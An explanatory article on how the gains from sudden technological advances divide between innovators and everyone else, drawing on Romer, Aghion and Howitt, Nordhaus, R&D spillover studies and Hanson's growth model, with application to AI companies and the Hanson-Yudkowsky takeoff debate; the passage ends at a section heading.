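# Localised and diffuse economic gains from sudden jumps in technology

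## What localised and diffuse gains are

When a technology suddenly becomes much cheaper or more capable, the *localised gain* is the part of the benefit that stays with the project, firm or country that made the advance. The *diffuse gain* is the part that spreads to users, rivals and other industries. Nearly every advance produces some of both. The mix matters most for very large advances, such as machines that could do most human work. A company that kept most of the gain from such machines might grow richer than many governments. If the gain spread widely instead, it could make the whole world richer without putting anyone in control of it.

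### One firm and a cheaper service

Suppose customers buy 100 billion units a year of a service such as parcel sorting, at $1 a unit. Competition holds the price at what every supplier spends to provide a unit, including wages, machines and a normal return to the owners. Then one firm finds a method that costs 50 cents a unit. If the whole industry used it, this would free $50 billion of labour and equipment a year for other uses. Who gets that $50 billion depends on what happens to the method.

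If the firm keeps the method secret and can expand fast enough to serve everybody, it charges 99 cents a unit, takes the whole market and earns $49 billion a year, while customers save one cent a unit.

It could instead license the method to its rivals for 30 cents a unit. Their cost becomes 80 cents a unit, competition pushes the price down to match, and the firm gains $30 billion while customers gain $20 billion. The firm could ask for a higher royalty, but that would give rivals a reason to have their own engineers develop an alternative.

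Or rivals copy the method after a year. The firm has one very good year, then the price falls to 50 cents and the extra profit disappears. Over twenty years, without discounting, the sums come out like this:

| What happens to the method | Firm's extra profit | Customers' saving | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps it secret and serves everyone | $980bn | $20bn | 98% |
| Firm licenses it at 30 cents a unit | $600bn | $400bn | 60% |
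| Rivals copy it after one year | $49bn | $951bn | 4.9% |
| Rivals copy it after one year, and the firm can serve only 40% of customers until then | $19.6bn | $950.4bn | 2% |

These figures hold the number of parcels fixed. At 50 cents, people would send more parcels, which would increase customers' gains. Discounting would slightly raise the firm's share where rivals copy the method, since the firm's gains arrive first. The table also leaves out the losses to sorters who lose their jobs and to owners of machines that nobody wants any more.

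Secrecy can shrink the total gain as well as change how it is divided. If the secretive firm could never serve more than a tenth of the market, the economy would save $5 billion a year instead of $50 billion. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) raises a similar worry by contrasting two futures for AI. In the "diffusion" scenario, applications spread across industries and give a lasting lift to what the economy can produce. In the "concentration" scenario, adoption stays with specialist providers and hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres), and returns level off.

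### Three different questions

Arguments about who gains from a big advance tend to slide between three questions:

1. What share of the value does the innovator keep? (This is the *capture share*.)
2. Whose growth rate rises?
3. Who ends up producing most of the world's output?

The bottom row of the table shows that a firm can capture a small share of the value and still make a fortune. The firm keeps 2%, which is close to the economist William Nordhaus's estimate for American innovators, and makes almost $20 billion in a year. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection built around blog posts from 2008, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a race to build software copies of human brains, where the gains would be larger. He expected the successful investors to keep only a small fraction of the social value, but thought the leader might still make many trillions of dollars.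 He doubted that it could take over the world.

How a gain is divided is separate from its effect on growth. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so a $50 billion saving raises world output by about 0.05%, once. Growth then returns to its previous rate, whether the firm keeps 98% of the gain or 2%. To raise the growth rate lastingly, an advance has to make further investment or discovery more productive year after year, and the resulting growth may occur far from the inventor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked why the country with the most knowledge does not pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked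 out. He contrasted this with early humans and chimpanzees, where the gap kept widening because human genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

To end up with most of world output, a firm or country has to *outgrow* the rest, which means growing faster than everyone else for a long time. If a firm produces $50 billion a year in a $100 trillion world and grows at 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%, it reaches half of world output after about 33 years. If everyone else also grows at 30%, world output doubles every two years and eight months, far faster than it has historically, but the firm's share stays at 0.05%. Growth can therefore be very fast without anyone taking over, and evidence that growth will speed up is not enough by itself to show who will own the resulting output.

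### Private and social returns

In growth theory, *capital* is anything that helps make products people want. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, counts a musician's skills as capital and the concert as the product. *Productivity* is the amount of output a given set of inputs yields, so the new sorting method doubles productivity in that one industry. People can also use capital to make more capital, as when a firm builds another sorting centre, and the *rate of return* is how fast this happens. If $100 of capital becomes $105 after a year, net of wear and tear, the return is 5%. Investors fund the most promising projects first, and the *marginal project* is the one with the lowest expected return among those they undertake.

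The investor's own return is the *private return*. The *social return* counts what everybody gets, the investor included, and the difference between the two is a *spillover*. Hanson writes the relation as

r = i × A

where A is the total return on an investment, r is the return to the investor, and i is the fraction the investor receives, which he calls the "internality". For the world economy of 1995 he put r at 5% and A at 10%, which makes i one half. That half is an assumption and not a measurement, and Hanson admitted that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily.

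The gap matters because investors decide based on the private return, while the growth of the whole economy depends on the social return. Suppose the sorting firm had to spend $30 billion on research to find its method, expected rivals to copy it within a year, and could serve only 40% of customers until then. It would earn back $19.6 billion and lose $10.4 billion, so it would not try, and customers would miss out on $950 billion in savings. Economists usually have this kind of case in mind when they say markets underinvest in research.

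Private returns can also exceed social ones. Suppose two firms race for a twenty-year patent on the method. If one spends enough to finish a month ahead of the other, society gets the method a month sooner, which is worth about $4 billion, and the firm collects $600 billion of licence income that would otherwise have gone to its rival. Here i is far above one. If investments across the economy were like this on average, they would on balance harm the people who did not make them. Hanson also thought that races use up most of the return above the market rate, because each contestant starts earlier than it would without rivals. The winner's prize may therefore be enormous, but much smaller after subtracting what all the contestants spent.

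### Why ideas spread, and why they do not spread completely

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) classifies goods by two properties that explain why competitors can copy the sorting method. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it prevents another's. For example, two firms cannot run their parcels over the same conveyor belt at once. A good is *excludable* if its owner can stop other people from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, but excludability also depends on the law. Encryption and copyright both make a computer program more excludable. The sorting method is nonrival because any number of firms can use it at once. It is partly excludable because a patent or a locked door keeps some firms from using it for some of the time.

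Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. A little sugar and some cheap salts, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. Any number of parents can use the recipe without using it up. Jones contrasts one more computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which could do the same for any number of workers.

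Romer worked through the economics with a disk-drive maker. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. That comes to 2 million megabytes of storage (the paper prints "trillion", evidently a slip). A second identical factory with another 100 workers doubles the output to 4 million, and nobody has to design the drive again. Had the firm put 20,000 hours into the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could build. So doubling everything, design time included, gives 200,000 drives of 30 megabytes, or 6 million megabytes, three times the original output. With A for ideas, X for all the rival inputs, F for the output they yield together and λ for any number above one:

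F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

In words, doubling the factories and workers doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it.

If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue covers the wages and the factory but not the design. To pay for the design, the firm has to charge more, which means it has to stop others from copying the drive, as firms in Romer's model do. But anyone in the model can start designing new goods, and entry continues until expected profits just repay the cost of the design. So a firm can have a monopoly over its own product and still earn no more than it would from an ordinary investment. Even a patent that prevents all copying leaves a spillover, as Jones notes, because later researchers learn from earlier ideas.

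Localised gains from an idea therefore always depend on some barrier, which may be legal, technical or simply that nobody else has worked the idea out yet. Rival inputs are another barrier, because a competitor who has read the patent still needs buildings, machines and trained staff. This is also why diffusion can take years even when nobody is keeping secrets. According to the IMF article, earlier technologies with very wide uses produced broad gains only after long investment in skills, management and institutions.

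### Emulations, takeoffs and capability jumps

A *brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do that person's work. Writers also call emulations "ems", "uploads" or "bots". They matter here because they would undermine Romer's contrast between a design, which anyone can copy, and the ability to add, which belongs to a single human body. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An emulated accountant would be a file, so a second copy would need no training, only a computer to run on. The skill would become nonrival, while the computer would remain rival. Much of the dispute about who would gain from emulations is about how long one project could keep such files to itself and how many computers it could get.

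*Takeoff* can mean either the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it or the period in which the economy moves to much faster growth, and people often confuse the two. Yudkowsky insists on the distinction, pointing out that Hanson's emulation economy might double every few months without containing a mind smarter than the smartest human. A "hard" takeoff, or "foom", is a very fast takeoff in the intelligence sense.

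A *capability jump* is a large improvement in what a technology can do, arriving faster than the economy can adjust. The sorting method is a small example. Suppose the firm's cost instead fell gradually from $1 to 50 cents over twenty years, at about 3.4% a year, with rivals always one year behind. If the firm served the whole market and priced just under its rivals' costs, it would still collect about $50 billion in total. But it would collect only $1.8 billion to $3.4 billion a year, and its cost advantage would never exceed about 3 cents a unit. With the jump, it gets the $50 billion in one year, while its rivals' costs are still double its own. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about what the firm can do with that year, above all whether it can use it to produce the next jump.

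### Where the question came from

This form of the debate starts with a June 1998 paper in which Hanson asked what it would take for one technology to set off explosive growth. He answered that it would have to raise the return on the marginal project worldwide. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog over whether a single AI project could suddenly get far ahead of all others. When Hanson listed factors that let the best competitor pull far ahead of the field, Yudkowsky complained that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Take-off". Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%, according to the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky described an "extremely local" and an "extremely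 global" takeoff side by side. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Tom Davidson (2025) explored how the leading country might grow fast enough to control more than 99% of world output once AI can do roughly any mental work a person can. Forethought (2025), which published the essay, describes it as speculative and says Davidson holds its conclusions lightly. In the IMF's concentration scenario, by contrast, AI that stays in a few hands leads to disappointing growth.

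## How much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps

The parcel-sorting firm kept between 2% and 98% of the value of its method, depending on what its rivals could do. Growth theorists have built models that explain where in that range an inventor's share should fall. Other economists have looked for the inventor's profit in national statistics and company accounts.

### What an inventor cannot charge for

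Each new idea in Romer's model is the design for a new kind of machine. The designer holds a patent that never expires and rents the machines to firms that make final goods. As the only supplier, the designer charges more than the machines cost to provide. The markup depends only on the share of final output that goes to pay for machines. If that share is a third, the most profitable price is three times cost.

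Suppose machines built to one design add $900 million a year to output. The firms that use them pay $300 million in rent, and providing them costs $100 million, so the designer makes $200 million. The same capital would have produced $300 million if it had gone into other machines, so the net benefit to society is $600 million, of which the designer keeps a third.

That third leaves out the spillover to later inventors, who learn from a patented design without paying for it. In the model, doubling the number of existing designs doubles the rate at which an engineer produces new ones.

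Both leaks draw people away from research, and the effect on growth can be large. Suppose machines, skilled workers and unskilled workers each account for a third of final output. People discount the future at 2% a year, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If every skilled worker did research, the stock of designs would grow by 8% a year. Romer's equations then put a quarter of skilled workers in research and give growth of 2% a year. The best allocation would put seven eighths in research and give 7%. These inputs are illustrative, and the model assumes that new ideas never get harder to find, which makes extra research look very attractive.

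### When a newcomer takes its rivals' profits

Machines in Romer's model never become obsolete, which he admitted was unrealistic. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt made obsolescence central to *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). In their model, a newcomer invents a better version of an existing product and takes over the market, and the old monopolist's profits disappear.

Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year from a piece of software. A newcomer writes a version that is worth $1 billion a year more to users, charges the old price and takes all the customers. The old firm's $10 billion a year now goes to the newcomer, a transfer economists call *business stealing*. Users gain $1 billion a year, which is also the whole gain to society, so the newcomer's private return is ten times the social return.

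The example depends on the old firm not cutting its price in response. If the old firm cuts its price to cost, the newcomer can make only about $1 billion a year, and users get the $10 billion that used to be the old firm's profit.

The newcomer's profits do not last either. If r is the interest rate and p is the yearly chance that somebody else invents something better, a profit of π a year is worth

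V = π / (r + p)

At an interest rate of 5%, $10 billion a year forever would be worth $200 billion. If the newcomer has a 20% chance of being replaced each year, the same income is worth $40 billion. But the next inventor builds on the newcomer's version, so society keeps the improvement after the newcomer loses the market. Private returns are therefore too high in one respect and too low in another. Aghion and Howitt showed that a market can do too much or too little research, and that too much is more likely when improvements are small and monopoly profits are large.

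### How Nordhaus got 2.2%

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated the capture share for the whole of American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. *Schumpeterian profits* are what innovators earn on top of a normal return for their investment and risk. (Joseph Schumpeter was the economist who argued that temporary monopolies reward innovation.)

The method relies on when profits rise. If innovators passed on every saving at once, prices would fall as fast as costs, and profit margins would be no wider in periods of fast productivity growth than in slow ones. If innovators kept a lot, margins would widen when productivity sped up. Nordhaus put the relation like this:

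M = αh / (λ − h)

Here M is Schumpeterian profit as a fraction of output and h is yearly productivity growth. The innovator keeps a fraction α of a new saving in the first year, and that profit then shrinks at rate λ as patents expire, competitors copy and better products arrive. Each year, innovators collect αh on new savings plus what remains of their profits on older ones. The denominator contains −h because the older savings were made when costs were higher, so they are slightly larger relative to today's output.

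If innovators at first kept half of each new saving as profit, those profits shrank by 10% a year and productivity grew by 2% a year, Schumpeterian profits would be 12.5% of output. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a plain-language summary of the paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the same inputs but gives the result as 2%, apparently by mistake.

The American data looked nothing like that. In the first of Nordhaus's regressions, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.39 points on the gross profit margin. When growth is slow, the equation makes this slope roughly α/λ. He assumed that profits shrink by 20% a year, so

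α = 0.391 × 0.20 = 7.8%

He ran the regression eight ways, using annual figures or ten-year averages, levels or changes, and a straight line or a curve. The estimates of α ranged from 5.9% to 10.4%, and he settled on about 7%. Schumpeterian profits were between 0.4% and 0.7% of output, and 3.8% of corporate profits over the whole period.

Booms can raise profits and measured productivity together for reasons that have little to do with innovation, but this does not seem to have made α look too high. Ten-year averages, which smooth out much of the business cycle, gave higher values of α than the annual figures did. The decay rate seems a weaker point in the estimate. Nordhaus tried to estimate it from the same data and got negative rates and wildly different capture shares, so he took 20% from evidence on how long patent holders keep paying renewal fees. The 7.8% would fall to 3.9% with a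 decay rate of 10% and rise to 15.7% with a rate of 40%.

To get from a first-year share to a lifetime share, suppose an innovation saves society $100 in its first year. The saving lasts for ever and grows with the economy at 3% a year. Nordhaus discounts at 10%, so the present value is $100/(0.10 − 0.03), or $1,429. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, and that profit shrinks by 20% a year relative to the saving, so its present value is $7/(0.07 + 0.20), or $26. The innovator's lifetime share is

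0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27 = 1.8%

Nordhaus reports 2.2%. The gap probably comes from rounding, since his eight estimates of α average 8.3%, which gives 2.2% in the same formula. His estimates of the innovator's share range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

Most of the fall from 7% to about 2% happens because society's gain goes on forever while the innovator's profit fades. But how much of that gain to credit to the innovator depends on when somebody else would have found the same method. If that would have happened ten years later, the innovator gave society only ten years of the gain. Over those ten years the saving is worth $719 and the innovator's profit $24, so the innovator's share is 3.4%, which is still small but almost twice the earlier figure of about 2%.

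The 2.2% also excludes the ordinary return on research spending. If a firm spends $1 billion on research and earns $1.1 billion in present value, only the extra $100 million counts as Schumpeterian profit. The estimate is an average across very different kinds of knowledge. The NBER paper contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large fraction of the gain.

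### Share prices in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, investors paid very high prices for shares in computer, software and communications companies, then known as the "new economy". Nordhaus asked what capture share would have justified those prices. He supposed that these industries made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy, or $500 billion, and that their productivity had started to grow by 15% a year. The value they produced would then rise by about $75 billion each year.

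If entrepreneurs kept 90% of this value and their profits faded slowly, the companies' market value should have risen by $5.8 trillion. That is close to what happened between 1995 and 2000. With a capture share of 7%, the rise should have been only $410 billion. (A footnote gives the higher share as half instead of 90%, but the fourteenfold gap between the two answers fits 90% better.)

Nordhaus thought 90% was wildly unrealistic. He wrote that "U.S. capitalism grinds Schumpeterian profits into such a fine powder" that they hardly show up in national data. He also had reason to expect innovators in these industries to do worse than average, because imitators could enter as easily as they could. The online toy shop eToys had a good idea, but Toys "R" Us could copy it and already knew how to sell toys (both later went bankrupt). Information is also expensive to produce and very cheap to copy.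 Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once meant hiring scholars and a publisher, but by 2004 some electronic encyclopaedias were free. In 2000, near the peak of the boom, three central industries of the new economy together lost $8 billion.

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a revised version of the paper, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on the fallacy in the title. Someone who learns to turn lead into gold would overestimate his fortune if he calculated it at the current price of gold, because the price would fall if he made a lot of it. If other people learned the trick, the price would fall to the cost of lead and a furnace.

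The dot-com crash supported Nordhaus's view that the average firm keeps only a small share of the value its innovations create, but a few firms can still make enormous gains. Amazon lost most of its market value after the bubble burst and later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Private and social returns to research

Other economists start from research spending and ask who benefits from it. This is difficult to answer because one firm's research can help or hurt another. A maker of jet engines and a maker of power-station turbines may work on similar engineering problems but sell to different customers, so each can learn from the other without losing business. Two makers of kitchen mixers that use quite different technology have little to learn from each other, but if one builds a better mixer, the other loses sales.

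Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found a way to separate the two effects in data on American firms. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with data extended to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. They measured how close two firms were in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they held, and how closely they competed by comparing the industries they sold in. For each firm, they then added up all other firms' accumulated research twice, giving more weight first to firms with similar patents and then to firms with similar products.

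A correlation would not prove much here, because something like rising demand for medical scanners could raise both research and productivity at several firms at once without any of them learning from the others. Both teams therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits for research. These made research cheaper for some firms than for others, depending partly on which states their inventors worked in.

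The results of Lucking and colleagues imply that when other firms in similar technology have 1% more accumulated research, a firm's output is 0.231% higher. With 1% more research of its own, its output is 0.015% higher. When competitors have 1% more research, the firm's market value is 0.086% lower, and the calculation treats half of that loss as lost output and the rest as lower prices. The median firm has $2.345 of output for every dollar of accumulated research. So the returns on an extra dollar of research are

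social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

When a firm spends an extra dollar on research, total output rises by about 58 cents a year and the firm's own output by about 14 cents. Only 3.5 of those 14 cents come from the firm becoming more productive. The other 10 or so come at its rivals' expense, which is the business stealing in Aghion and Howitt's model. Total output still rises because firms with similar technology gain much more than rivals lose.

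The private return here is 24% of the social return. Excluding what the firm takes from rivals, the figure is 6%. With the same formulas, the 2013 study gave a private return of 20.7% and a social return of 55.0%, a ratio of 38%. Converting the regression results into returns involves assuming that all firms are the same size and have the same links to other firms, which is not true. Bloom and colleagues found that research at smaller firms had lower social returns, because those firms tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use the results.

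The gap between private and social returns changed little between 1985 and 2015, with the main exception around the dot-com boom. From 1995 to 2004, the effect of other firms' research on a firm's market value was about 48% larger than in the late 1980s. Lucking and colleagues put this down to the stock market's enthusiasm for firms that did a lot of research.

These figures are below Hanson's assumed internality of one half, but his number covers all investment, not just research. The owner of an office block keeps most of the benefit of building it, so the fraction for the whole economy should be higher than for research. Given the research figures, one half seems less arbitrary as an upper guess, but it is probably too high for a technology whose main cost is research.

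Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoided tracing benefits from firm to firm altogether. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who wrote about Romer.) They imagined that the United States stopped all research for a year and then resumed exactly the same projects. The country would save 2.7% of one year's GDP. It would then reach every later level of income a year late, and so be about 1.8% poorer in each future year. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 1.8% of income for ever is like losing 36% of one year's income. The benefit for each dollar of research is therefore

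(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = $13.30

This is a 67% annual return on the money. The method includes failed projects and duplicated work, since both are part of the 2.7%. It does not count business stealing as a gain, since sales that move from one firm to another do not raise GDP.

The calculation credits research with all growth in income per person, with no delay. Jones and Summers gave several reasons why that might be too generous. If research takes ten years to pay off, the return on each dollar falls from $13.30 to $8.10, and if it takes twenty years, to $4.90. Many new ideas are also useless until somebody builds new equipment around them. If all the investment that raises capital per worker is counted as a cost of innovation, the return is $4.00. Other adjustments raise the estimate, such as counting longer lives and benefits to foreign countries. ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarised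 the range in the 2020 working paper as $4 to $20.

Jones and Summers did not estimate what share of the benefits innovators keep, but adding an assumption from Romer's model gives a rough figure. If people keep starting research projects until expected profits just repay the cost, innovators get back about $1 in present value for each dollar they spend. That is 7.5% of the $13.30 in benefits per dollar spent, or 25% of the $4.00 in the version with all capital costs, where the dollar also pays for new equipment. The true shares could be lower because governments fund some of the research and don't try to profit from it.

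| Source of the estimate | What counts as the innovator's gain | Share of social gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Profit above a normal return | 2.2% |
| Lucking and colleagues | The firm's extra output, including sales taken from rivals | 24% |
| Lucking and colleagues | The firm's extra output from its own higher productivity | 6% |
| Jones and Summers, research only | Enough profit to repay the research | 7.5% |
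| Jones and Summers, all capital costs | Enough profit to repay research and new equipment | 25% |

The share an innovator captures depends on how it is measured, so estimates of 2% and 25% may be compatible. Profit above a normal return seems the most relevant measure for judging whether one project could get far richer than everyone else, because a project that only earns back what it spent has not become richer relative to investors who put their money elsewhere.

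### From ordinary innovations to one very large one

Hanson expected investors in a successful brain-emulation project to keep only a small fraction of its social value. Nordhaus's average is also low, but it comes from half a century of mostly modest improvements, and he stated his pricing rule only for small innovations. There are reasons to expect a very large jump to be different, though not all of them suggest that the innovator would keep more.

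A large cost reduction changes the price a monopolist wants to charge. The parcel sorter example shows this if we now assume that halving the price makes people send four times as many parcels. If the firm's cost falls to 50 cents a parcel while everyone else's stays at $1, its most profitable price is just under $1, and it keeps almost all of the gain of about $50 billion a year. If its cost falls to 10 cents, its most profitable price is 20 cents, because it can then sort 25 times as many parcels. It makes $250 billion a year and customers gain $400 billion, so its share of the gain is only 38%, even with perfect secrecy and unlimited capacity. That share would fall towards a third if its cost fell further.

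The firm could earn more by charging each customer the most that customer will pay. Romer ruled this out in his model by assuming that designers cannot monitor how people use their machines. A company that sells access to an AI model running on its own computers can see much of how its customers use it, so it might be able to vary its prices more than a machine maker could. It could also stop selling access and use the model to compete with its customers, although it would then need equipment, staff and licences like theirs.

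The innovator's lifetime share depends as much on how fast the profits disappear as on the first-year share. The next table shows the lifetime share for different first-year shares and decay rates, using Nordhaus's formula and his growth and discount rates.

| First-year share | No decay | 5% a year | 20% a year | Halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 13% | 4.6% |
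| 90% | 90% | 53% | 23% | 8.3% |

An innovator who starts with 90% of an innovation's value but loses half of the remaining profit every year ends up with about 8% of the total. To keep most of the value of a large jump, a project needs both a high initial share and years without serious competition. For AI, whether a project gets those years depends on how far rival models lag behind the leader.

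Very fast progress could make innovators much richer without any change in these shares. With a first-year share of 7% and a decay rate of 20%, Schumpeterian profits in Nordhaus's equation are 0.5% of output when productivity grows by 1.3% a year, roughly the American average in his data. They rise to 7% of output at 10% growth and 21% at 15% growth. At 20% growth the equation is undefined because it divides by zero: old profits fade no faster than costs fall.

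This estimate is rough because faster progress would probably also make products obsolete sooner, which would raise the decay rate. The equation also adds up the profits of all innovators, so one firm would collect the 21% only if it made every improvement itself. Still, a small measured share in a slow-growing economy is not good evidence that innovators' profits would stay small in a fast-growing one.

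Nordhaus's average is also a poor guide to any single project. Suppose innovators captured nothing from 95% of all innovation by value and kept 44% of the value of the other 5%. The average would be 2.2%. Whether a big jump in AI belongs to the 5% depends on factors the average doesn't measure, such as how easily competitors can copy it.

Suppose an invention doubled world output from $100 trillion to $200 trillion. An inventor who kept 7% of the gain in the first year would collect $7 trillion, which is far more than any company has ever earned but only 3.5% of the new world output. Even an inventor who kept the entire gain would have only half of world output, and would still have to grow faster than everyone else to end up with nearly all of it.

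### Reading AI companies' revenue

The sales of AI developers and chip makers don't show how much of AI's value those firms keep, though people often cite them as evidence that a few firms are capturing the gains. For example, a developer that sold $50 billion of AI services a year and spent $30 billion on computing and $12 billion on staff and other costs would have $8 billion left. If its investors had put in $100 billion and could have earned 10% elsewhere, they would have needed $10 billion, so the developer's Schumpeterian profit would be minus $2 billion. If its customers had been willing to pay up to $150 billion for the services, they would be $100 billion better off.

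Some of the localised gain in this example may go to a supplier. Suppose $15 billion of the computing bill goes on chips that cost $5 billion to design and make, including a normal return. The chip maker then gains $10 billion, while the developer gains nothing. Adding the chip maker's $15 billion of sales to the developer's $50 billion would count the $15 billion twice, since the developer pays for the chips with money from its customers.

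How much a developer appears to keep also depends on how training costs are counted. A developer may report a profit on its current model and still lose money overall because it is spending more than that profit on the next one. If competitors release something better within a year, spending on the next model is closer to a cost of staying in business than to an optional investment.

Revenue figures for private companies also need care. The press usually reports them as "annualised revenue" or a "run rate", which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and they are unaudited when they appear. A company whose monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December ends the year with a run rate of $36 billion but has sold only $24 billion. Listed companies publish audited annual accounts, so a listed chip maker's annual sales are more reliable than a private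 developer's run rate, although they still measure sales rather than captured value.

A fall in price can reduce sellers' revenue while increasing the value customers receive. Suppose customers buy a billion AI tasks a year at $10 each, and competition then cuts the price of the same quality of work to $1. On those billion tasks, sellers' revenue falls from $10 billion to $1 billion and customers save $9 billion. Customers will probably also buy more tasks at the lower price, which adds to their gain. Measuring how much of the benefit has spread to users therefore requires tracking the price of a fixed capability rather than the price of the newest model, which may cost the same as the old one and do much more.

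The value of free services is harder to measure because they have no price. Economists sometimes ask people how much money they would accept to go without a service for a month. If 100 million users would each want $20 a month, the service is worth $24 billion a year to them, even if its owner earns nothing from them. The answers depend a lot on the survey's wording and on whether people believe they will really lose the service. They also leave out the service's effects on other people, such as writers who lose commissions to it.

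Surveys of businesses that use AI are also easy to misread. If most firms in an industry adopt AI and few report higher profits, AI may not have made them more productive. Or it may have made all of them more productive at once, and competition may have passed the savings on to their customers, as happened when the parcel sorter's rivals copied its method. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the firms' output and prices changed. If a few early adopters do report higher profits, those gains may disappear when their competitors catch up.

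One can apply Nordhaus's test of the 1990s boom to AI companies. If their stock-market value exceeds what investors have put in by $1 trillion, and they capture 2.2% of the value they create, the social gains have to be worth about $45 trillion in present value. At his growth and discount rates, that requires a benefit of about $3.2 trillion in the first year, or roughly 3% of world output. If the companies instead start with 90% of the gain and lose a fifth of their profits each year, a first-year benefit of $300 billion is enough. A high valuation can therefore mean that investors expect AI to be extremely useful, that they expect its owners to keep an unusually large share of the benefit, or that they are repeating the alchemist's mistake.

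## When a new technology speeds up the whole economy

The parcel sorter's method could make one firm very rich while the world economy went on growing at its old rate. In his 1998 paper, Hanson worked out what a technology would have to do to raise that rate a lot. His model has four equations and treats all capital, including skills and research, as a single kind:

r = p + a·g

A = A(s)

r = i·A

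g + n = s·A

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| g | Yearly growth of consumption per person | 2% |
| n | Yearly growth of population | 1.4% |
| p | Discount rate: how much less people value consumption for each year they wait | 3% |
| a | Risk aversion: how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| r | Return an investor gets on the market | 5% |
| A | Total return on the marginal project, after wear and tear | 10% |
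| i | Internality: the fraction of the total return that the investor gets | 50% |
| s | Fraction of capital at work making more capital | 34% |

People who expect to be richer later will value an extra dollar less then, so they save only if the return makes up for that as well as for the wait. With a = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows by 2% a year, savers therefore want a return of 5%, with 3% for the wait and 2% for the growth in consumption.

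Technology determines which projects are possible. Investors choose the best ones first, so the return, A, falls as the share of capital used to make more capital, s, rises. If s is 34% and A is 10% a year, total capital grows by 3.4% a year. With the population growing by 1.4%, capital per person grows by 2%.

The 34% covers education and research as well as factories, but not the replacement of worn-out capital. Including replacement, at 5% of capital a year, raises the figure to 56%.

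### Solving for growth

To find the return that goes with each level of savings, replace r in the first equation with i·A, and g with s·A − n:

i·A = p + a·(s·A − n)

A·(i − a·s) = p − a·n

A = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s)

Putting this A back into g = s·A − n gives

g = (s·p − i·n) / (i − a·s)

The paper prints a different expression for g, with s·(p − n) in the numerator. When a = 1, this expression equals s·A, which is g + n, so it gives total growth instead of growth per person. The 1995 figures confirm this. A is 1.6% / 0.16 = 10%, and g is (1.02% − 0.7%) / 0.16 = 2%, as in Hanson's table, while the printed expression gives 3.4%. The error makes little difference when growth is very fast, because population growth is then a small part of the total.

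The paper's second error is in the condition for the curve to have the right shape. It gives p < a·n, but when a·s is below i, a positive return requires p > a·n. With a discount rate of 3% and a = 1, population must grow by less than 3% a year. This fits Hanson's remark that population growth must stay below twice its current value.

These formulas give the return that would persuade people to save a given fraction. Whether any projects offer that return is up to technology. Here is what faster growth would take, with everything except s at its 1995 value:

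| Savings s | Return A needed on the marginal project | Investor's return r | Growth per person g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

When people save little, the return that investors want rises only slowly with the savings rate. It goes from 1.6% when savings are zero to 3.2% when they reach 25%, so better technology mostly leads people to save more. Near a savings rate of 50%, the return that investors want rises very steeply, so better technology hardly changes savings and instead raises returns and growth. Hanson described these as two modes of the economy and placed the world of 1995 in the slow one.

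In the bottom row, $100 put into the least promising project that anyone funds would have to become $260 within a year. The investor would get $80 of the $160 gain, and other people would get the rest. To do this, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital, because any inputs it didn't improve would become bottlenecks.

Growth of this kind is also diffuse. If the last project funded pays its investor 80%, anybody with savings can earn about 80%, and there is no reason for the inventor's money to grow faster than other savers'. The high return that makes the whole world grow fast therefore also makes it harder for one firm to outgrow the world. People without savings would have to rely on wages and spillovers.

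### Does saving have to be finely balanced?

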